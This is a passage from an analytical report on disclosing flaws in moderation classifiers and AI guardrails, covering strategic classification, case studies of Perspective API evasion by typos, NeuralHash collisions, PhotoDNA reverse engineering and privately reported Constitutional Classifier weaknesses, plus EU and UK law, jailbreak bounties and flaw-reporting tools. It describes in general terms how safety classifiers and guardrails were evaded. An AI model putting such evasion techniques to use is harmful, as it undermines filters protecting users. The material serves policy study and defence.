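Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn from the classifier's decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, examine what happens when people have to guess the rule in this way. Each person sees some examples of past decisions, infers an approximate classifier f̂ and adapts to that. The organisation still uses a classifier f designed for people who know it exactly. The "price of opacity" is the resulting difference in error:

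price of opacity = error when people adapt to f̂ − error when people adapt to f

A positive price means that publishing the rule would have made the classifier more accurate.

In the school example, suppose parents guess that the threshold is 85 when it is really 90. Families with 51 to 84 books buy enough to reach 85, and families with 85 to 89 buy nothing because they think they already qualify. The school rejects both groups, so an error of only five books makes every qualified family with fewer than 90 books lose its place. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result changes in this way the enlargement set. They prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever this set's share of the population is more than twice the error rate of f when people know it.

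In the simulations in "Strategic Classification in the Dark", keeping a classifier secret increased its error rate even when people had many examples of its decisions to learn from. In an artificial population, the increase was about 50 percentage points when people saw only a few examples. It levelled off at about 30 points after roughly 100 examples, even though most people's guesses about the rule were by then very accurate. On 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, the increase was about 9 points with few examples and still about 4 with 4,096. When applicants had few examples, the secret classifier also rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have accepted had they known the rule. Applicants with few connections on the site did worse because they had fewer decisions to learn from.

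These results assume that the organisation raises its threshold expecting everyone to know the rule, then hides the rule. If it could predict how people would guess the rule, it could train its classifier for those guesses, and Ghalme and colleagues show that this restores the usual learning guarantees. The loan labels also came from the site's own risk scores rather than from whether people repaid.

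The result is harder to apply to moderation because the enlargement set, the people who would pass under a published rule but fail under a secret one, has different members. In lending, many of them are good borrowers who are rejected by mistake. With a hate speech filter, some are evaders who guessed wrong, and the operator wants to catch them. Ghalme and colleagues confirm that the price of opacity can be negative, meaning that secrecy can reduce the classifier's errors. Secrecy in moderation hurts people whose harmless posts are flagged and who would gladly reword them if they knew what had triggered the filter. Organised groups that trade tips probably fare better, like the well-connected loan applicants.

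An operator can also disclose part of a rule instead of publishing or hiding all of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models an organisation that announces a set of possible classifiers, including the real one. People then update their beliefs about which classifier is in use and adapt to those beliefs. Finding the most useful set to announce is NP-hard if people's prior beliefs can take any form. In practice, an operator would have to use judgment about what to disclose. For example, it could tell a user which section of the policy a post seems to break without revealing the score.

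Legal scholars disagree about how much weight to give the danger of gaming. Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky argued in 2018 that automated decisions are a continuing series of moves and countermoves, and that the law affects who can make which moves. On this view, a duty to explain a decision rule also helps people who want to game it, and lawmakers have to weigh that against accuracy and fairness. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg replied in 2019 that people can game decision rules in fewer situations than organisations claim, even after substantial disclosure. They would look at how closely the measured features track what the decision is meant to judge, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions.

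Text classifiers do badly on all three of Cofone and Strandburg's tests. Individual words are only loosely related to hatefulness, anyone can change them, and when a reworded threat gets through, the classifier has made an error. Cofone and Strandburg's argument still counts against blanket secrecy, because publishing a false positive rate or the definition of hate speech helps evaders very little. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* separates from the security reasons, so a company that says it withholds its error rates to protect users may be doing it to protect its sales.

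### What happened with software flaws

The evidence on how companies and attackers respond to disclosure is much better for software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a company that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Companies reacted faster to severe flaws, and open-source developers were faster than others. The data are old, from 2001 to 2003 according to Shape of Code (2016), a blog that re-examined them.

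In the earlier calculation, repairing flaws two and a half times as fast wouldn't justify immediate publication. The average repair would take about 12 days instead of 30, but with 200 evaders instead of 10, the total would rise from 300 evader-days to 2,400. The case for publishing is stronger if the company would otherwise do nothing.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006) that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. Patching an already public flaw reduced attacks, but patching a previously unknown one caused a spike, presumably because attackers could work out the flaw from the patch and use it against people who had not installed the patch.

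*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares researchers' full disclosure of security flaws with more limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks began earlier and reached more of the potential targets, though their total volume did not change. The effect was greater when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because attackers prefer to act when defenders are busy. Early attacks matter most if defenders need time to prepare. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites a finding that the number of exploits grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure, so half of the first year's exploits would come in the first three months.

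The likelihood that attackers would have found a flaw anyway varies widely. A RAND study of more than 200 flaws unknown to the software's makers found that such flaws can go undetected for years, according to *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017). More recent figures from Mandiant, a security company, suggest that attackers have become much faster. According to DeepStrike, another security company, those figures show that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to 5 days in 2023, and has since reached minus 7. DeepStrike takes the negative number to mean that attacks begin before the patch, while Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* takes it to mean before public disclosure. Either reading weakens the assumption that attackers won't exploit a flaw while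 it is being privately repaired. But the average excludes the many flaws that nobody exploits.

The comparison with software holds best for how companies respond, since a moderation company facing bad publicity has much the same reasons to hurry as a software company. It holds less well for repairs, because a patch removes a software flaw, while retraining a classifier usually only reduces the number of similar texts it misses. The spike in attacks after a patch should also depend on who holds the model. Outsiders can't compare the old and new versions of a classifier that stays on a company's servers, and no customer is left running the old one. If the guardrail is downloadable, they can test both versions themselves and then look for operators who haven't updated.

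Attacks on classifiers are also harder to count than attacks on software. Security software can recognise and log attempts to use a known flaw, but a hateful post that gets past a classifier isn't logged, because the classifier would have had to detect it first. To find out whether publishing a flaw led to more evasion, an operator would need people to label random samples of posts from before and after publication, including posts that the classifier passed.

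## What followed when flaws in deployed systems became public?

No operator seems to have published such counts from before and after a disclosure. For a few systems, though, the public record shows how quickly operators reacted, what they changed and what outsiders learned. That record is most complete for Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier.

### Perspective's quick reply and slow repair

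Jigsaw opened a public demonstration of Perspective on February 23, 2017. Four days later, Hossein Hosseini and three colleagues posted *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They showed that slightly altered insults scored far lower than the originals, and that some harmless sentences scored almost as high as abusive ones. Their employer, the University of Washington, mentioned no private warning to Google in its announcement. If the team began testing only after the demonstration opened, Google had at most four days' notice.

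Jigsaw replied within a week. According to Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017), project manager CJ Adams praised the study and conceded that the model recognised only patterns similar to toxic examples it had seen. He invited researchers and users to submit corrections, which Jigsaw would use to improve the model.

About 18 months later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, scored nine of the sentences again with the same alterations and also tried one of their own. The last column below shows how many sentences would have exceeded 0.8, the default threshold in the commenting software Talk.

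| Version of the nine sentences | Average score | Sentences above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, 2018 | 0.94 | 9 |
| Altered, 2017 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Same alterations, 2018 | 0.72 | 3 |
| New alteration, 2018 | 0.34 | 0 |

Jigsaw had clearly improved the model, but six of the nine altered insults would still have got past a site that used Talk's default. Aalto University's *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for love* therefore overstated the improvement when it said that Perspective had become resilient to the 2017 alterations. The nine sentences had also been public for a year and a half, and Jigsaw had asked for corrections, so the model may have learned these examples better than similar ones. The new alteration brought every sentence's score below 0.40, the upper limit of what Perspective labelled "unlikely to be considered toxic".

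Jigsaw's own researchers reported in 2018 that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and the company later ran a public competition to reduce the problem. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), an outside audit, credits criticism with improving Perspective "in leaps and bounds" but still found results it called concerning. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective still flagged LGBTQ content too often.

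The clearest sign that an outside report influenced the design is in Jigsaw and Google's own paper on the next model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2018 study and tests the new model on deliberately disguised text. The model reads raw bytes instead of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it depends less on recognising familiar spellings. It did better than the old service at every level of disguise, although all the models tested got worse as the disguise increased. Further training on disguised comments restored the new model's accuracy on such text. Some of this redesign would probably have happened anyway, because Jigsaw also wanted one model that could handle many languages.

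The new model went live on December 9, 2021, for ten languages that Perspective had not previously supported. When Lees and colleagues wrote their paper, nearly five years after the first report, the older system still produced the standard score for English, the language in which both outside teams had tested the service. English-language users could get the new model's score only as an experimental option.

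Outside tests continued to find problems after the update. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) built a new benchmark and found what they called "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language.

Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes, so these reports are hard to match to particular repairs. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a widely used collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%. An outsider can't tell from these figures how many of the changes corrected false alarms and how many introduced misses.

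The service is now in its last months. Jigsaw said it would accept requests for access only until February 2026, and it attributes the closure to its changing priorities and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool, not to the flaws. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so people can still study its behaviour. But after December, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to submit new text or check whether old weaknesses were fully repaired.

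None of these studies measured whether commenters evaded Perspective more often after February 2017. Engadget and the BBC article *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos* both gave working examples of the method, so it reached far more people than a technical paper usually does. The service still grew after the publicity.

### NeuralHash and the plan Apple dropped

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would use NeuralHash to compare photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. It published a technical description of the system but not the weights of the neural network. But an early copy of the network was already on people's phones, and within two weeks a developer had extracted it and shown others how to run it. Almost immediately afterward, someone produced two different images with the same hash.

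Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second hash on its servers would catch false matches. It paused the plan in early September, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers, and abandoned it in December 2022.

Academic work also raised a privacy concern. According to Madden and colleagues, the first study of NeuralHash's robustness found that a hash could reveal information about its picture, such as the kind of object shown. Apple has since changed the algorithm and kept the later version confidential.

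Apple paused the plan about two weeks after the extraction and four weeks after the announcement. By then it faced criticism over both the hash's flaws and surveillance, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Much of the criticism was about surveillance. Opponents feared that governments would force Apple to search for other material, an objection that would apply equally to a hash nobody could fool.

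Evasion could not rise either, because Apple never switched the system on. The case does show that secrecy is weak protection for a program that runs on customers' devices, because every customer has a copy and only one of them needs to extract and share it.

Abandoning the plan may also have left abuse images undetected, which a full account of the disclosure would have to include. Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, notes that Apple filed 267 reports of child sexual exploitation with the US clearinghouse in 2023, while Meta has filed more than 84% of all reports every year since 2019. However, the two companies run different kinds of services, and nobody knows how many reports Apple's plan would have produced.

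### What secrecy did for PhotoDNA

Microsoft kept the details of PhotoDNA confidential. Madden and colleagues report that companies must sign non-disclosure agreements to use it. Outsiders nonetheless extracted a version of the software, worked out its likely steps and published ways to evade it, as described earlier.

Secrecy probably slowed the testing of image hashes. Madden and colleagues say the hashes haven't been thoroughly tested mainly because they are new and have no public source code. Novelty is a poor explanation for PhotoDNA, which was released in 2009, long before the attacks by Prokos and colleagues in 2023 and Steinebach's reconstruction in 2024. Part of the delay may also be due to a lack of interest before 2021, when Apple's plan drew much more attention to image hashing.

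The lack of source code also limited researchers' tests. Madden and colleagues worked with compiled programs that could process only one image at a time, so they used just 100 images. They say an earlier study used 30. Such small samples make it harder to settle the disagreement over how robust these hashes are.

Outsiders eventually tested Microsoft's claim that nobody could reconstruct a picture from its PhotoDNA hash. The claim matters because a reversible hash would turn every company's hash list into a collection of abuse images. A blog post suggested that the hashes might contain enough information to produce a similar picture, and Madden and colleagues then trained a network to attempt this. It had some success with handwritten digits and with portraits, two kinds of picture that vary little, but failed with more varied pictures. The reconstructed portraits were too vague for anyone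 to recognise the original face.

That is fairly reassuring, and Microsoft could have learned it years earlier by letting independent researchers run the test. Secrecy delayed public analysis but didn't prevent it. Its effect on private analysis is unknown, because any offenders who had analysed PhotoDNA before the researchers did would have had no reason to publish.

### What X published and what it kept back

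X, formerly Twitter, has tried publishing most of a system while withholding its most sensitive part. It released code for its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Elon Musk promised a new release every four weeks, with notes explaining the changes. Such notes would have spared Perspective's users much of their confusion.

Another release followed on August 13. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, puts it at 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one and says it includes the weight given to each signal. X gave outside researchers access before the release, and they trained and ran its scoring model themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026).

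The two news reports seem to disagree about whether X released its moderation systems. ETV Bharat reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said anyone can now run the systems that filter out posts that break the rules. Kumari, relying on TechCrunch, reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok, a language model from X's sister company, to predict whether a post might break the rules. X said it did this to stop people from using the information to get around its rules or create spam.

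Both accounts can be true if the published filters act on labels, such as hateful or dangerous, that the withheld systems assign. An outsider can then see that a certain label removes a post from recommendations, but not why the post received the label. Someone who suspects X of hiding political opponents' posts could check whether the filters treat all labelled posts alike, but that check would not detect bias in the labelling.

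X partly makes up for this with a page that shows users the labels on their own account and recent posts. The pilot covers randomly chosen accounts that are at least a year old and have posted ten times in the past month. The page helps people labelled by mistake, but an evader can also post several versions of a message and check which ones were labelled. The age requirement and random selection limit such testing for now.

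Four days after X released the code, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the feed weights a copied link 40 times as heavily as a like, gives new authors a bonus, and counts negative reactions against a post. Fifteen days after the release, Houghton (2026) advised musicians in *X Opens Algorithm* on how to adapt their use of video, replies and links. Work on strategic classification predicts this kind of adaptation, but musicians who post more video to rank higher aren't evading moderation. There is no published evidence yet that hateful posts became harder to catch after the release. Because X kept its classifiers secret, we would learn little about the risk of publishing them even from good evidence that hateful posts had not become harder to catch.

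### A guardrail repaired in private

In September 2025, Anthropic described flaws in its guardrails that had been reported to it privately. Testers from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, had found several weaknesses in early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic says it repaired. One of them led the company to restructure part of its safeguards instead of blocking a single attack.

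Anthropic described the weaknesses in general terms after the repair, so other developers learned which kinds of problem to look for and evaders got no finished attack. This resembles the case with the fewest evader-days in the evader-day calculation. However, the account comes from Anthropic, which benefits if the repair looks successful, and it gives no failure rates from before and after the repair. The testers were also official partners with special access, and an outside researcher who reports a flaw uninvited may get a slower response.

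### Data that would show an effect

These cases are a poor sample because a flaw that an operator quietly repaired, or that only evaders know about, leaves no public record. Perspective is prominent partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than closed competitors, whose failures nobody can document in the same way. There is also no way to observe what would have happened to Perspective if Hosseini's team had kept quiet.

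Labelling random posts would measure evasion directly but takes a lot of work. Suppose one post in 1,000 is a harmful post that has got past the classifier, and publication doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, an operator would need people to label about 23,500 posts from before publication and as many from after it.

An easier method is to wait until the operator has repaired the flaw and then run the repaired classifier over stored posts from earlier months. Posts that the old version passed and the new one flags are likely cases of evasion, and moderators could check a sample of them. The operator could then plot how often people used the flaw before anyone reported it, between publication and repair, and after the repair. This works only if the operator has kept the posts and a record of model versions, and it misses any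 evasion that still gets past the new version.

A rise in attempts to use a flaw after its publication could have other causes, such as an election or a change in the rules. Comparing the published flaw with similar flaws that remained secret would help to rule these out. An operator with many private reports could go further by randomly choosing which flaws to describe publicly soon after repair and which to describe months later. If attempts to use a flaw increased only after its description appeared, publication would be the likely cause. This experiment would be reasonable for flaws that let insults into a comment section, but not for flaws that let through weapons instructions.

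Illegal images need a different measure, because an altered copy that escapes matching produces no report. More evasion would therefore tend to lower the number of reports, but Grimm finds that the total has grown steadily for a decade, largely because there are more social media accounts. He also finds that half of the organisations he surveyed publish either no figures or severely flawed ones. A better measure would be how often the hash fails to match known images that police seize or users report. Investigators could calculate this rate for each month before and after someone publishes an attack, without releasing any images or hashes.

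## Who may see error rates and flaws under law and company policy?

Platforms and police hold most of the data needed to measure error rates, so outsiders depend on what the law or a company lets them see. In the European Union, the main law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives the public, auditors, researchers and regulators different rights. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The act covers services that carry, host or search other people's content. It's less clear whether it covers the guardrail around a stand-alone chatbot, so people who find flaws there depend mostly on company policy.

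### An error rate that hides the misses

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires providers to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Most providers report once a year. Article 42, in the text the Council of the European Union published in 2022, requires very large services to report every six months and to break accuracy down by official EU language.

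The Digital Services Act doesn't define "accuracy". In *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out that the literal meaning, the share of all decisions that are correct, doesn't suit problems where one class is much rarer than the other. The act also doesn't specify which data to test on or who decides the correct answers.

Suppose users write a million posts on a platform, of which 10,000 are hateful. The classifier removes 5,000 posts, of which 4,500 are hateful, and 200 users get their posts restored on appeal.

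| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removals reversed on appeal | 200 of 5,000 | 4% |
| Removals that were wrong | 500 of 5,000 | 10% |
| Decisions that were correct | 994,000 of 1,000,000 | 99.4% |
| Recall | 4,500 of 10,000 | 45% |

The platform could publish 4% as its error rate, although the classifier misses more than half of the hateful posts. That figure could stay the same even if the classifier missed more of them. The 99.4% accuracy is no more informative, because a classifier that removed nothing would score 99%.

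Estimating recall requires labelling posts that the classifier left up. A random sample of 10,000 such posts would contain about 55 hateful ones, which would place recall between roughly 39% and 53%. Repeating this in all 24 official EU languages would take 240,000 labels. A platform can label fewer posts by sampling more heavily from those that scored just below the threshold, but it still has to pay for the labelling.

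### What platforms publish in practice

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy describes a case in which published counts leave the main question open. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual content roughly doubled within a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled.

Meta's error rate therefore more than doubled when measured per appeal, but it may have changed much less when measured per removal, because removals had also doubled. Neither figure measures the share of removals that were wrong, since many people never appeal, or the content that Meta missed.

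Davy, a former data scientist in the trust and safety team at the design company Canva, considers the accuracy figures published under Article 15 so far "essentially meaningless". He blames the drafting of the law. In a 2020 consultation, the Commission asked companies which figures they already published voluntarily, and the final requirements closely resemble that list.

In 2019, experts Meta had commissioned recommended that it publish precision and recall, and warned against using reversals on appeal as the only public measure of accuracy. Meta replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such figures, though it already used them internally. Ambiguity is a real difficulty, but Meta could publish how often its labellers disagreed alongside them.

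Reports have at least become easier to compare. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) required very large services to use a common template from the second half of 2025. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) accordingly has a separate file on automated moderation. However, Davy notes that the template didn't change how the law defines the measures.

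Platforms must also upload their reasons for restricting content to a public database. The European Commission says the database's categories now match those in the template, so anyone can look for inconsistencies between the two. However, the database records only restrictions, so harmful posts that nobody caught don't appear in it.

### What auditors found

Article 37 requires very large services to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors may inspect internal data and premises, and if the result isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will respond to their recommendations. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines the first audit reports, which cover 19 services and mostly date from 2024.

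X left out error rates and safeguards for its automated systems. Meta's platforms, Snapchat and YouTube failed to give accuracy by language, and Booking.com omitted five languages. Article 42(2) covers both moderation staff and accuracy by language. Zornetta's table shows that eight of the 17 services assessed under it did not fully comply or could not be assessed. LinkedIn could not be assessed because it had no documented list of the steps and systems behind its figures.

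These findings show that auditors can detect missing figures and poor records. They are worse at judging whether a figure is meaningful, because the rules set few benchmarks and auditors often assess a company against its own definitions. A platform that accurately calculates the 4% in the example above could pass an audit, even though that figure does not show how much harmful content it misses.

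Auditors also rarely compared disclosures with one another. X reported 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, but it had marked no decisions in the public database as automated. Its auditor still found that X had met its duty to submit decisions to the database. Zornetta recommends common audit standards and a requirement to reconcile platforms' reports with the database.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 2025 audit reports on 21 platforms and two search engines. KPMG has an interest in the subject, since it audited Amazon's store in the first round.

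Companies must publish their audit reports, but Article 42(5) lets them remove passages that would expose confidential information or create significant security vulnerabilities. Regulators still receive the full version, with reasons for each removal. This exception covers the audit and risk reports but not the accuracy figures in the regular transparency reports, so a company can't use it to withhold its accuracy for each language.

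### Researchers and regulators under Article 40

Vetted researchers can ask for data that the public never sees. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or platforms' measures against them. If the national regulator approves, it sends the platform a request for the data.

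The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". Its request must propose another way of providing suitable data, and the regulator decides within a further 15 days.

A researcher could, for instance, ask for a random sample of posts with the classifier's decisions, label the posts and calculate recall for each target group. They would need to submit new text to find out how the classifier handles altered text. The right to "data" may not cover this, so even a vetted researcher might be unable to measure robustness.

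Article 40 also requires researchers to make their results public free of charge "within a reasonable period". It sets out no procedure for warning the platform about a flaw before publication, but the wording leaves time to do so. A careful researcher could publish the error rates and withhold the posts that got past the classifier.

The Commission adopted the detailed rules for this kind of access in July 2025, and they took effect that October. Their main features include a central application portal and mediation procedures, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Under the rules, published on EUR-Lex, platforms should also publish catalogues of the data researchers can request, but should consider the risks of making even this information public. Davy expects the requests to take some time to produce useful findings.

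A separate provision gives researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to data that anyone can already see on a platform. They could use this data to estimate how much hateful material remains visible, but they could not estimate recall without also knowing what the platform removed. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data.

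Regulators have the broadest rights. They can demand any data they need to check compliance and require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. They may use the data only for supervision and must take account of trade secrets and security. In principle, a regulator could ask for the internal recall figures that Davy wants published.

### The United Kingdom's accuracy standards

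Section 121 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use accredited technology to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. For abuse material, the order can cover private messages. Ofcom can accredit a technology only if it meets minimum accuracy standards that the government has approved.

In December 2024, Ofcom consulted on how to set these standards. One option was to audit the evidence that a developer supplies, and another was to add independent performance tests. An audit alone is cheaper but relies on the developer's choice of test data, which is also a weakness of the DSA audits. By the end of 2025, the government had not approved any standards, so Ofcom could not yet order anyone to use accredited technology.

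Groups such as Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group object to scanning private messages, however accurate it is, because it would undermine encryption and treat everyone as a suspect. Better accuracy would address only part of this objection. If a system wrongly flagged one image in a million and a service carried a billion images a day, it would flag 1,000 innocent images daily. Child protection organisations reply that without detection, images of abuse keep circulating in places where nobody can report them. An accuracy standard can help both sides estimate the number of false alarms, but it can't determine how many are acceptable.

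Ofcom can already require a company to carry out a specified test and let officials view the results remotely, which would help in testing classifiers. Independent researchers have no equivalent right. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a scheme for access to data, but they had not created one by the end of 2025.

### When a successful test is a crime

Measuring the recall of a classifier for child abuse images requires a collection of such images, and possessing them is a crime in most countries. In the UK, a researcher could argue that they had a legitimate reason, but only after being charged, and few universities would let them take that risk. Most outsiders therefore test with legal substitutes, as in the hash tests described earlier, and can't be sure that the results apply to real abuse images.

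To find out whether an AI image generator's safeguards work, a tester has to try to make it produce an abuse image. If the test finds a flaw and the generator produces the image, the tester may have committed the more serious offence of making it, for which UK law offers no general defence of legitimate reason.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce abuse images. The bill was still before Parliament at the end of the year. The change would help only a small number of approved testers, so unaffiliated researchers could still be prosecuted.

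Longpre and colleagues warn that submitting evidence of a flaw may itself be illegal. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and found guidance on child abuse material in only one, the AI Incident Database. A person who came across such an image by accident might send it to the developer in good faith and commit another offence by doing so.

### Bounties and safe harbours

For most other guardrail flaws, company policy matters more than criminal law. Many AI companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but these programmes often exclude a classifier's misses. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI's main bounty focuses on conventional security flaws, and Google sends reports of content violations through a separate channel. Anthropic's bounty for model safety is open only to invited researchers.

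The terms can also prevent participants from publishing. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Secrecy is sensible for a jailbreak that could help somebody build a weapon, but a blanket agreement also covers harmless facts, such as how many attempts succeeded or how long the company took to respond. A narrower agreement could keep working prompts secret and still let participants publish these numbers after a fixed period.

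Researchers who test without an invitation may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit for breaking the terms of service. They face the same risk on social networks, where testing a live filter can mean posting material that the rules forbid. In March 2024, more than 300 researchers and other signatories called on AI companies to adopt a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules.

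Companies have some reason for caution, because someone who is caught trying to obtain dangerous instructions can claim to be a researcher. Registration before testing, or a requirement to report findings privately, would make such claims easier to check. A company that offers a safe harbour can give up its own legal claims, but it can't bind prosecutors or other companies, so its promise doesn't protect anyone who produces an illegal image.

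Legislation can offer firmer protection, but existing laws are patchy. Longpre and colleagues describe the US exemptions for security research on copy-protected systems as limited. The EU requires software manufacturers to have a process for coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and publish it after the manufacturer has had time to fix it. A hateful post that slips past a classifier may not count as a software vulnerability under such rules.

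### How FLARE-AI handles a report

Since AI developers rarely seem to pass reports on to competitors, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several models has to notify each company separately. The reporting forms have from 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

FLARE-AI, presented in 2026, lets someone reporting a flaw fill in one form for many recipients. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear.

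A flaw report has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The core fields identify the system, classify and describe the flaw, and list its likely effects. A reporter can add steps for reproducing the flaw, evidence, and separate ratings of its severity for individuals and for society. Developers told the team that they also need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it. The means of access matters because a company's own chat website may have different guardrails from another firm's product built on the same model.

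FLARE-AI suggests who should receive the file, based on the reporter's answers. The reporter can then choose from dozens of AI developers, security agencies and incident databases, or just download the file. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy by default, which avoids creating a single store of unrepaired flaws that could be stolen.

In FLARE-AI, reporters state whether they intend to publish, where and how soon, with "1–30 days" as one possible answer. Among the older forms, only those of Google and CERT, a coordination centre for software flaws, include this question. Recipients can use the answer to put urgent cases first, but FLARE-AI doesn't set a publication date, require recipients to respond by a deadline or require reporters to wait for a repair. If several companies need different amounts of time, somebody still has to negotiate a common date.

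Sending a working jailbreak to more recipients warns more defenders but creates more places it could leak from. FLARE-AI's design therefore sends the full technical details to developers and only the public information to incident databases. That seems the right division for a guardrail flaw, since a public database needs to record what kind of content got through, not the exact wording.

FLARE-AI's form blocks reports of child abuse material and directs the reporter to specialised authorities. Some experts had suggested also accepting a cleaned-up report that named the affected model without describing the material. Blocking all such reports is safer for the reporter, but the developer may learn of the flaw later, or not at all if the authority doesn't pass it on.

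The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports. No evidence yet shows whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs, and the team lists both questions as future work.

### Comparing the kinds of access

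Under the DSA, each group can check different things and holds different information that could leak:

| Who has access | What they can check | What they could leak |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Published error rates, edited audit reports and reasons for restrictions | Nothing that isn't already public |
| Vetted researchers | Recall and precision, if they receive and label suitable samples | Users' data, missed posts and weak categories |
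| Auditors | Whether published figures match internal records | Trade secrets and unpublished test results |
| Regulators | Compliance as a whole, including how a platform designs and tests its algorithms | Full audit reports and sensitive data from many companies |

Platforms have a good case for restricting access to the missed posts and test results in the right-hand column. A leak of private messages would also harm users, even if it revealed nothing about the classifier. The case for restricting recall and precision figures is much weaker, for the reasons given earlier.

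Researchers argue that checks by people a company selects or pays can't replace independent ones. The first audits support this argument, since an auditor accepted X's database submissions despite an obvious mismatch. But a right that only affiliated academics can use leaves out many journalists and independent testers, who have found important flaws. The public-data provision covers some non-profit researchers, though it doesn't let them see a classifier's scores.

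Civil-liberties and other civil society groups want evidence because automated moderation can silence lawful speech. Davy notes that a coalition of such groups has asked platforms to support their claims about moderation with numbers. Publishing precision for each language and affected group would show whose lawful posts get removed most often. Civil society groups also have reason to resist unlimited data sharing, because the posts in a researcher's sample belong to people who never agreed to take part. Small samples with names removed reduce the privacy risk but make it harder to measure errors for small languages and minorities.

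## Can robustness be checked without revealing the classifier?

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a fact about its classifier publicly without revealing the classifier. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that such proofs work, in principle, for a very wide range of claims. They would suit platforms that refuse access to their models to protect trade secrets, but researchers have so far proved robustness this way only for fairly small networks.

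### Committing to a model

The company first publishes a commitment, a short string that it calculates from the model's weights and a random number. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the company cannot later find different weights that match it. The company then calculates a result from the weights, such as the lowest score in a region, and publishes it with a proof that it was calculated correctly from the committed weights. The company can always prove a correct result and has a negligible chance of getting a false one accepted. People who check the proof learn only that the result is correct.

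Roughly, the proof turns the calculation into equations between hidden numbers and tests them at random. For example, if a company claims that one large table of numbers is the product of two others, a checker can multiply both sides by the same random list of numbers and compare the results. If the claim is false, the results almost always differ. The company adds random masks so the tests don't reveal the hidden numbers.

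### FairProof, step by step

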